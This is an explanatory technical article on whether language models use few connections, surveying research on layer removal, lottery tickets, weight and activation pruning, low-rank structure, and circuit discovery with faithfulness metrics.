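Nobody can test every path in a large model, so researchers usually skip whole layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did this in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, using ten school maths problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much every later layer's output changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often caused large changes. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers, but it affected the prediction of the next word about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another.

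This would remove many long paths. If we count each layer as one node, the model has 2⁸⁰ paths, or 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the last 40 layers had no effect on one another, a path could go through at most one of them, leaving 2⁴⁰ × 41 paths, or about 45 trillion. That is 27 billion times fewer, but still far too many to study one by one. The measured effects were also small rather than zero.

Models can lose many layers at once and still do well on some tests. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although its performance on maths suffered.

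These results could mean that most layers do little, or that many layers do the same thing and can compensate for one another. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found evidence for the second explanation. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, the middle layers changed the stream by similar, small amounts for 99.6 percent of tokens. Across about 200 published training results for other models, the part of the prediction error that depends on depth fell roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of layers. Squared error falls in the same way when many independent estimates are averaged. After controlled experiments with small networks, Liu and colleagues concluded that most layers work like such an average.

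If 40 layers make equally good estimates, removing one raises the squared error by only 2.6 percent, but removing all of them would be disastrous. A researcher who deletes layers one at a time could wrongly conclude that none matters. Redundancy might make the model easier to explain, since one description could cover many similar layers, but it doesn't mean that only a few paths carry the signal.

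### Longer paths on harder problems

How many layers seem important depends heavily on the type of test. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed single layers from two models with about 8 billion parameters. When the models only had to score the given answers to MMLU questions, only the earliest layers seemed important. When they had to write out their answers to the same questions, removing middle and late layers also reduced accuracy substantially. On school maths problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B greatly reduced accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

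In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found even greater fragility on AIME24, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. As they removed layers from Qwen3-8B, its MMLU score fell slowly, but its AIME24 score collapsed when they removed just one and was close to zero once 10 percent were gone. In separate tests with limits on reasoning length, the model performed fairly well without one layer but not without two or three. Further training on 10,000 examples didn't restore its original performance.

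This doesn't prove that hard problems need long paths within the network, because a model writes thousands of words to solve one, and small errors can accumulate. If removing a layer gave each word a 0.1 percent chance of ruining the solution, a 1,000-word solution would survive 37 percent of the time and an 8,000-word solution 0.03 percent of the time.

Several studies have tested whether models use more layers on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found that later layers mattered no more for harder maths problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, estimated the layer at which a model stops building new features and starts refining its prediction. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, one measure gave layer 43 for everyday sentence completion and layer 46 for both school and competition maths.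 Another gave layers 57 to 60. They acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. A late layer also doesn't imply a long path, because a signal may reach layer 46 after skipping most of the layers before it. Graphs of features can show path lengths on a single prompt more directly.

Other results suggest that models do adapt to difficulty. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, a 2025 paper on choosing which layers to skip or repeat, found that harder tasks led to more even use of the layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gave models chains of two to ten family relations and asked how two of the people were related. The answer had to be a single token, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps. In some of the larger models, plausible answers appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Models trained further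 on this task adapted more clearly, especially when the training didn't preserve their general language abilities.

A model can use more layers without using longer paths, since the extra layers could work in parallel. But combining ten relations two at a time takes at least four successive rounds, even if the model handles separate pairs in parallel. Paths through three components would be too short for this unless one component could combine more than two relations at once or the model used a shortcut.

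## What pruning and lottery tickets show about connections

Skipping a whole layer removes thousands of neurons at once, while pruning usually sets individual weights to zero. People prune mainly to make a network smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. Many networks still work after losing most of their weights, but this doesn't necessarily mean that few of their connections matter.

A pruning study may find that a small network can learn a task as well as a large one, or that a trained network still works after compression, but neither result means that a trained network uses few connections on each input. A compressed network might use all its remaining weights on every input. Conversely, a network that has memorised a million unrelated facts might recall each one with a handful of weights, but if every weight helps to store some fact, compressing the network would lose facts.

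### Lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero. An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, estimated how much removing each weight would increase the network's error. According to *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a paper on pruning a small language model, magnitude pruning later turned out to work well in large networks if the remaining weights were trained further. By 2018, researchers could remove more than 90 percent of some networks' weights without reducing accuracy. But when they trained the surviving connections from scratch, the resulting networks were less accurate.

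Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to train such small networks successfully:

1. Give a network random initial weights, save a copy of them, and train the network.
2. Remove a share of the weights, typically the 20 percent closest to zero.
3. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved initial values.
4. Retrain the smaller network, and repeat from step 2.

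After 15 rounds, about 3.5 percent of the weights remain (0.8¹⁵). The table shows the results for four image classifiers. Lenet recognises handwritten digits, and the other three sort small photographs into ten classes.

| Network | Original weights | Largest gain in accuracy | Weights left at that point | Weights left when accuracy fell back to the original level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
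| Lenet | 266,000 | 0.3 points | 13.5% | 3.6% |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.4 points | 4.6% | 2% or less |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 points | 11.1% | 2% or less |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 3.3 points | 26.4% | 2% or less |

The smallest subnetwork of Lenet that matched the original had about 9,600 weights. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its initial weights happened to suit the task. When they kept its connections but drew new random initial weights, accuracy began to fall with 21.1 percent of the weights left, compared with 2.9 percent for the winning ticket. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) reports that in deeper networks, resetting the remaining weights to their values from early in training works better than resetting them to their initial values.

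These experiments show that small networks can learn the task, but not that the full network relies on the same few connections. A ticket is trained separately and may end up working differently. Pruning can even create an ability that the full network lacks. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on a large image network with untrained, random weights. The researchers removed connections without changing the remaining weights and found a subnetwork that matched a smaller trained network. The full network couldn't classify images, so the ability came from choosing which connections to keep.

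A network may also contain many winning tickets. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (Bebchuk and Shavit, 2026) studies small networks in which a known pattern of weights represents each feature. In successful tickets, the features started out close to their final patterns, and this mattered more than which weights survived. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that pretrained language models contain many subnetworks suitable for further training by reinforcement learning, and that even a random choice of weights works if it includes enough of them.

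### Pruning large language models

Repeatedly retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers developed methods that prune a trained model in one step, using a small sample of text. SparseGPT, published by Frantar and Alistarh in 2023, adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the ones it removes. Wanda, from about the same time, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights first. For example, a weight of 0.1 with a typical input of 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 with a typical input of 2 scores 2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

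For several years, models pruned with these methods got much worse once they lost more than 50 to 60 percent of their weights. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Unseen Frontier* that this "sparsity wall" came from the methods, which are designed to preserve each layer's output separately, so small errors build up. Their method minimises the whole model's prediction error, and removed up to 90 percent of the weights. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached 99 percent in *Hidden in Plain Sight* by removing weights gradually while training continued.

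The table gives their results for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta released in 2023. The results are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among five equally likely tokens.

| Weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then more training | Gradual pruning during training |
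| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 70% | 26 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | failed | 35.5 | 19.7 |

How many weights a model seems to need therefore depends heavily on the pruning method. The best results also involved training on 524 million tokens, during which the remaining weights could compensate for the removed ones. These results show that a much sparser model can predict text fairly well, but they don't show how the original model used its connections.

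Perplexity also makes the pruned models look better than they are. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) removed 90 percent of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and got a perplexity of 21. The model's average score on seven mostly multiple-choice tests fell from 60.2 to 38.8 percent. Another version, which magnitude pruning had ruined, had a perplexity of 48,000 and still scored 32.8 percent.

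### What pruned models lose

Pruning does more damage when a model has to work out and write its own answer. Jang and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it on school maths problems. Its score fell from 87.6 percent to 28.1 percent with 70 percent of the weights removed, and to 2.4 percent with 90 percent removed. In one example, the model with 70 percent of its weights removed calculated an overtime rate correctly but did not multiply it by the hours worked.

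In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to prune models that write out long chains of reasoning, then tested them without further training. The table shows the accuracy of a 14-billion-weight model.

| Weights removed | Mixed competition maths (MATH-500, harder levels) | Difficult competition maths (AIME-25) | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 54% | 73% |
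| 50% | 82% | 36% | 62% |
| 60% | 68% | 27% | 38% |

Part of this loss occurred because the pruned models often failed to stop. On MATH-500 problems that the original model had solved, the version with 60 percent of its weights removed reached its output limit 16 percent of the time. In 39 percent of its unfinished attempts at the benchmark, it had already found the right answer, usually in the first eighth of the text, and then repeated itself. Adding a single direction to the residual stream made the pruned models stop more often and raised average accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points.

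Pruning can also leave knowledge in place but make it harder to produce. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it in several languages on questions the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. For 12 percent of the English questions and 39 percent of the Swahili ones, the pruned model could still pick the right option but no longer produce the answer. In these cases, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

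Which weights seem unnecessary also depends on the text used to choose them, because a weight that is useless for ordinary text can still matter for arithmetic. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) found that reasoning models scored below 10 percent on school maths after losing 30 percent of their weights, when those weights were chosen using general web text. When 20 percent of the weights were removed, choosing them using maths problems instead preserved much more of the ability.

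### Why links survive when weights disappear

Even a model that works perfectly after pruning may have as many paths as before. In GPT-2 small, a neuron adds a vector of 768 numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron in a later layer multiplies each number in the stream by one of its own 768 input weights and adds up the results. The strength of the direct link between the two neurons is the dot product of the first neuron's output weights and the second's input weights. With only four coordinates, output weights of (2, 0, 1, 3) and input weights of (0, 5, 4, 0) give a link of 1 × 4 = 4. Half of the weights could be zero and the neurons would still be linked, as long as they shared one nonzero coordinate.

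Suppose each weight survives pruning with probability p, independently of all the others. A coordinate then has nonzero weights in both neurons with probability p², so a stream of width d gives

expected shared coordinates = d × p²

With d = 768 and a random half of the weights removed, two neurons would still share 768 × 0.25 = 192 coordinates on average. The chance that they share none is 0.75⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁻⁹⁶. Removing half the weights at random would thus leave practically every link in place, and GPT-2 small would keep its 4.7 × 10⁶⁰ paths at the level of neurons.

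The expected number of coordinates shared by a pair of neurons falls below one only when p, the fraction of weights kept, is less than 1/√768, or about 3.6 percent. At that threshold, about 63 percent of neuron pairs still share at least one coordinate. To cut 99 percent of these links, pruning would have to leave only about 0.36 percent of the weights.

Real pruning isn't random, so the overlap can be higher or lower than the independence assumption predicts. If all the surviving weights lie in the same tenth of the coordinates, the expected overlap is ten times higher. Wanda tends to increase overlap because it is more likely to keep input weights on coordinates with large values. But if two groups of neurons use separate halves of the stream, they share no coordinates, even with half their weights left.

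Pruning does weaken the links. Removing half the weights leaves a quarter of the products in the sum, so the link between two closely aligned vectors falls to about a quarter of its strength. Many of the remaining links may be too weak to matter, but this could also have been true before pruning. A link can also be absent when none of the weights are zero. For example, the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero.

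Wider models have a lower threshold. Qwen3-8B has a stream of width 4,096, so its threshold is 1/64, or about 1.6 percent. With 5 percent of its weights left, two neurons would still share about 10 coordinates. Only the version with 1 percent left is below the threshold, with an expected overlap of 0.4 coordinates. Even then, about 56 percent of neuron pairs would still have a link, because neurons in this model read the stream through two sets of input weights. The version with 1 percent left solved 2 percent of the school maths problems. Other researchers train models with almost all weights at zero from the start, so the model can adapt to having few connections.

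### Removing whole heads and layers

Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers, so it does eliminate paths. GPT-2 small, for example, would keep only about 17 million paths if one head per layer were enough.

Two early studies suggested that trained networks may not need many of their attention heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source text, with very little loss of quality. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that some layers needed only one head. More recently, according to *Scalpel and Brush*, a method called SPRINT improved the reasoning accuracy of language models by removing individual heads. But translation is a narrow task, and a general-purpose model may need the heads that translation doesn't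 use for other tasks.

Removing layers does more damage to hard reasoning than removing scattered weights. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (Monjur, Nahin and Chhabra, 2026) tested two models on competition maths and difficult science questions. Removing 10 or 20 percent of individual weights mostly left accuracy unchanged and sometimes improved it. Removing one or two whole layers, which hold 3 to 7 percent of the weights, reduced it substantially. One would expect this if scattered pruning leaves the links between neurons in place, though small weights also contribute less to begin with.

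Further training only partly repairs the damage from removing layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and its score on school maths problems fell from 79.3 to 0.9 percent. Training the whole remaining model on such problems raised the score to 51.5 percent. They also removed single layers and asked 200 questions like "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" Without certain middle layers, the model got far fewer right. Errors that accumulate over a long text can't explain this drop, because only the first token of each answer was scored.

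A model may also depend on a very small number of units. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for units that were highly active on four very different prompts. They counted every row or column of a weight matrix as a unit, which gives Llama-3.1-8B more than a million. Setting just 90 of them to zero reduced scores on four benchmarks to zero, while doing the same to 90 random units made little difference. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 random units lowered a maths score from 94 to 64 percent but left a general knowledge score unchanged, so testing only general knowledge would have missed the effect.

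### How many neurons are active at once

A network could have very few zero weights and still use only a small part of itself on each input. In older networks with ReLU units, many neurons output exactly zero. Most current language models use smoother activation functions that rarely output exactly zero, so researchers have to test how many small activations they can ignore.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For each token, they kept the largest activations in every MLP layer and set the rest to zero. They then found the largest share of activations they could remove while keeping 99 percent of the model's original accuracy, averaged over a set of tests.

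| Model | MLP neurons per layer | Share set to zero, pretrained model | Share set to zero, after instruction tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 52% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74% | 84% |

Larger models generally tolerated a larger share of zeroed activations, though not always, and the share varied considerably between tasks. Szatkowski and colleagues consider their figures a lower bound, since a method tailored to each layer might remove more. In a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, removing more activations made the answers longer, and some exceeded the length limit, much like those of the pruned models that couldn't stop generating text.

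Inactive neurons give more direct evidence about paths than weight pruning does, because a neuron with an output of zero passes nothing on. Counting only MLP neurons, Gemma 3 27B has about 10²⁶⁹ paths through its 62 layers. Switching off 84 percent of the neurons in each layer leaves about 3,400 per layer, which still form about 10²¹⁹ paths. The active neurons also change from one input to the next, so a neuron that an explanation can ignore on one prompt may be essential on another.

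## Low-rank structure in weights and in communication between layers

Pruning and inactive neurons reduce the number of connections an explanation has to cover, while low rank would reduce how much detail it needs about each one. Researchers use "low rank" for four things, any of which can hold without the others: a limit built into attention heads, a property of trained weight matrices, a property of activations, and a property of the changes that fine-tuning makes.

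### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can transmit. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into pieces of rank one. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a number called the singular value, and writes it along an output direction. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two pieces:

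- rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), which reads the direction (1, 1) and has a singular value of 4
- rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which reads the direction (1, −1) and has a singular value of 2

The matrix has rank two, and the first piece alone is its best approximation of rank one.

Exact rank is not very informative for trained networks, because a tiny amount of noise gives almost any matrix full rank. Researchers therefore use some form of effective rank, which gives small singular values less weight. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has rank 100. The squares of its singular values, often called the energy, add up to 199, and it takes 81 directions to cover 90 percent of that. An entropy-based measure, which equals the full rank when all singular values are equal, gives 88. But the stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the largest square,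 is only 199/100, or about 2.

### Heads, trained weights and activations

Each attention head in GPT-2 small has two 768 by 768 matrices. The query-key matrix determines how well two tokens' vectors match, and the output-value matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. The head's design limits the rank of both to 64. A head with random weights has the same limit, so the low rank isn't evidence that training makes a network simpler. Together, the twelve heads in a layer can also write in 12 × 64 = 768 directions, enough to span the whole residual stream.

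Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the rank of all the attention and MLP matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. The table gives the averages as a percentage of the maximum rank. The last column shows the results for the change in the weights after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of instructions and answers.

| Measure | Random matrices | Pretrained weights | Change from fine-tuning |
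| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 99.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 92.8% | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 71.6% | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Stable rank | 43.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% |

The pretrained weights have some unusually strong directions, but they are far from low rank. Covering 90 percent of the energy takes more than half of all directions.

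Directions with small singular values can also matter. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, sorted the singular values of Pythia-410m's matrices into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the largest tenth did the most damage, but in the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made little difference, but removing it afterwards greatly reduced accuracy. As with single weights, a small singular value can have a large effect if the input along its direction is large.

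Activations can have low rank even if the weights don't. If all inputs lie close to one plane, even a full-rank matrix transmits only two directions in practice. Staats and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yu and Wu, who found that transformers often combine low-rank activations with weights that are not low rank. The rank of the activations will depend on the text, since prompts for one narrow task are likely to use fewer directions than a varied collection. Low-rank activations can still contain many features, because superposition lets a model store many features in few dimensions.

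### The changes made by fine-tuning

The idea that fine-tuning makes simple changes goes back to Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Instead of training all the weights of a model, they trained only d numbers, and a fixed random map P turned these into a change to every weight:

new weights = pretrained weights + P(d trained numbers)

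"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of trainable parameters that reaches 90 percent of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, 207 parameters were enough for recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising equivalent questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. The target is fairly lenient, since a model that normally scores 85 percent needs only 76.5 percent.

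A low intrinsic dimension doesn't imply low rank. If a single trained number multiplies a fixed random matrix, the intrinsic dimension is one, but the change to the weights has full rank. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that limits the rank directly by writing the change to each matrix as the product of two narrow matrices. With a rank of 8, a matrix of 768 by 768 needs 12,288 trained numbers instead of 589,824. In the paper's experiments, raising the rank did not seem to add meaningful directions, though it notes that a task in a new language could need a much higher rank. *QuanTA* (2024) later found that the rank needed was low for RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and high for DROP, a reading comprehension test.

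LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough to adapt a model, but ordinary fine-tuning may work differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that low-rank LoRA adds strong singular vectors unlike any of the original ones, while ordinary fine-tuning does not. The rank of a change also depends on which layers are trained. *Behemoth* (2026) used ordinary fine-tuning to make a single edit to a small model whose matrices have a maximum rank of 256. About 40 directions or fewer captured 95 percent of the change, and training only some of the layers reduced that number, sometimes tenfold, with similar results.

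Two papers seem to disagree about the rank of the weight changes made by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the changes typically leave at least 70 percent of weights untouched but have more than 99 percent of full rank. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) calls such changes "low-rank yet effective". Altaf's table suggests that both could be right. The same fine-tuning change has 97.3 percent of full rank by one measure and 9.7 percent by another, because it has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

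Rounding may also explain part of the disagreement. When Altaf first trained models with weights stored at low precision, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed, because the computer rounded small changes away. In the reinforcement learning stage of another model, OLMo 2 1B, only 3 percent of the directions in the weight change were stronger than rounding alone could have produced.

A concentrated change also doesn't mean that the model learned something simple or useful. The most concentrated changes in Altaf's experiments came from training on text with its words in random order. In another test, Altaf took the singular values of the real change that turned Qwen3-0.6B into an assistant, gave them random directions, and added the result to the original model. The model's score on school maths problems fell from 59.5 to 5.8 percent, whereas the real change raised it to 64.5 percent.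 The two changes had identical ranks by every measure, so the difference in scores came from their directions.

### Directions that one head writes and another reads

Most research on these directions uses a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 small had found "name mover" heads that copy a name to the output and "inhibition" heads that reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name.

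Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these connections in the weights alone. They started with a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed, which is the size of the product of one head's output matrix and a later head's input matrix, relative to the sizes of the two matrices. The score was mostly noise for whole heads, and pairs known to work together often scored no higher than random ones. They then split each earlier head into its 64 rank-one pieces. One piece of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average for its connection to a name mover.

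In most cases, deleting one such piece lowered the name mover's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 percent. Scaling a single piece up or down could switch the name mover's attention to the other name. Another connection, from a head that detects repeated words, used two directions. These connections ran through the later heads' queries and values, but the method found no similar low-rank connection through keys.

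Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, also took the activations into account. If x is the current token's vector and y is the vector of a token it might attend to, a head's attention score is a sum of 64 terms:

score = Σ (x · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · y)

Here uₖ and vₖ are the directions that the head reads from the two tokens, and σₖ is the singular value. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. If the terms were 6, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, they would discard the last four and keep two. On 256 prompts, GPT-2 small's heads usually needed 20 or fewer of the 64 directions, and often two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mostly used one, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many because it has to compare whole vectors. Results on ordinary text were similar. The rule can make these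 counts low because it discards large terms that cancel.

They then traced which earlier heads wrote in the chosen directions. Removing one of these signals usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it made the model better, even though the edits barely changed the residual stream (cosine similarity before and after was generally above 0.999).

This kind of sparsity doesn't come from low-rank weights. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) found in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* that heads in Pythia-160M typically needed one to four directions on the same task, and that the largest contributions often came from the directions with the smallest singular values. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, the sparsity disappeared. They also trained a small artificial model in which a head had to attend whenever two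 particular features were present, and the head's strongest singular vectors lined up with those features. When the head had to respond to more features than it had dimensions, some features shared directions.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the approach to MLP layers. They trained a mask that kept as few singular directions of GPT-2 small as possible while preserving its predictions.

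| Task | Directions kept | Same answer as the full model | Accuracy, masked and full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Later year | 4.8% | 33% | not reported |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 86% | 75% and 77% |

In the second task, many years are valid, so a different answer isn't always wrong. Outside the query-key matrices, the directions that weren't kept still carried activations from a slightly altered prompt. They could supply everything the two prompts had in common, such as grammar, so the kept directions only had to carry the difference. The figures therefore don't mean that the model could work with only 9 percent of its directions.

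Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) produced the most detailed traces so far in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method treats each combination of an earlier component and a direction as a separate signal, and removes the most important signals until the head stops attending to the token. Most of the connections it found used a single direction. For the indirect object task, traces of GPT-2 small averaged 154 edges, compared with 639 for their previous method. For Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the number fell from 7,086 to 215.

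These traces list signals whose removal is enough to break the attention, but they can omit others that support it. If ten signals contributed equally and removing three was enough, the trace would list only three. The method also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal. The signal directions change with the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head read very different signals depending on which of the two names came first, so a short trace of one prompt doesn't fully describe the head.

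### What low rank does to the number of paths

Low rank makes each edge easier to describe. Fully describing how one vector of 768 numbers affects another takes 768 × 768 = 589,824 numbers. Describing how one head affects another takes at most 64 × 64 = 4,096, or 64 if the later head reads only one direction.

Low-rank structure does not remove the edges between heads. If a head writes in a random direction, about 29 percent of the vector's length typically falls within the 64 dimensions that a later head can read. Franco and Crovella observed that most earlier heads in GPT-2 small write at least something into the space that each later head reads. If the later head uses only one direction on a given prompt, the typical share falls to 3.6 percent. Most edges might then carry so little that an explanation could ignore them, but many small contributions can still add up.

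Treating directions as nodes also increases the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 23 trillion paths through its heads. If each of a head's 64 output directions is a separate node, there are 4 × 10³⁴ paths. Keeping only 9 percent of these directions in every layer would leave about 10²², still far more than the number through whole heads.

A connection with few dimensions can also carry a lot of information. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then the same list in a different order with one missing, and the model had to name the missing object. Three directions written by the inhibition heads largely determined which object a name mover head attended to. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space. When the researchers set the components along these directions according to the right answer, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from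 64 to 86 percent. With about ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may be one reason the model does badly on long lists.

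## Circuits found by switching parts of a trained model off

Pruning is meant to preserve everything a model can do, but a circuit only has to preserve one behaviour, so researchers can switch off much more of the model when they look for a circuit.

### Tracing a behaviour back from the output

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues. They looked for the attention heads that make GPT-2 small prefer "Mary" to "John" in the indirect object task.

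Their method, path patching, uses a second prompt with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so it has no right answer. They ran the model on the original prompt but replaced the values along one chosen connection with those from the second prompt. If the preference for "Mary" dropped, that connection had carried information about the names. They started at the output, where they found three heads that directly raise the score of "Mary", and then looked for the earlier heads that influence those three.

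The final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. They include the name mover heads, the inhibition heads, and heads that detect the repeated name. Two other heads lower the score of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these two keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

In a 12-layer model, 26 heads can form at most about 945,000 paths, compared with 23 trillion for all 144 heads. But the circuit also relies on MLP layers, which the researchers left on. When they switched off every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. Including the MLP layers raises the maximum to about 3.9 billion paths.

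### Automatic searches

ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also works backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's value with the value from an altered prompt, and permanently removes the edge if the output changes by less than a set threshold. On the task of choosing a later year, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. It runs the model separately for each edge, so it becomes slow for large models.

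Gradient attribution is much faster, because it estimates the effect of every node at once:

estimated effect = (a − a′) × gradient

Here a is the node's value on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the altered prompt, and the gradient measures how much the behaviour would change if a changed slightly. The estimate can be poor when the effect isn't linear. Suppose a node affects the output through ReLU(a − 1), and its value is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. The true effect is 2. The gradient at 3 is 1, which gives an estimate of 3. Using the gradient at 0, which is zero, gives an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two values, and with ten evenly spaced points it gives an estimate of 2.1.

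Researchers can also train a mask, which gives every edge a number between 0 (off) and 1 (on). They adjust all the numbers together so that the output stays the same while as many edges as possible are off. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) did this with CodeLlama-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Less than 0.04 percent of the edges were enough to match the full model's performance at evaluating logical expressions.

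These methods work for features as well as for heads and neurons. Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are features from sparse autoencoders. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) finds such circuits in GPT-2 small by using regression to predict each layer's features from as few features in the previous layer as possible, instead of switching off each edge in turn. On a test of grammatical judgement, its circuits did as well as those from an earlier method that relied on interventions.

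### Scoring a circuit

Researchers commonly use two scores. Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. M is the full model, C is the circuit, M∖C is everything outside the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every node switched off.

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with only the circuit on, 0.4 with only the circuit off, and 0 with everything off. Faithfulness is then 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. Despite its name, completeness should be low, because the rest of the model shouldn't be able to do the task without the circuit. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

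The size of a circuit depends heavily on how faithful it has to be. Elimadi found that GPT-2 small needed about 4,000 of its 32,491 edges to reach 90 percent faithfulness on the indirect object task, and 16,000, about half of the graph, to reach 95 percent. These figures are rough, because Elimadi tested only a limited set of sizes. On the later-year task, reaching 95 percent faithfulness took 8,000 edges, over 100 times as many as ACDC had kept.

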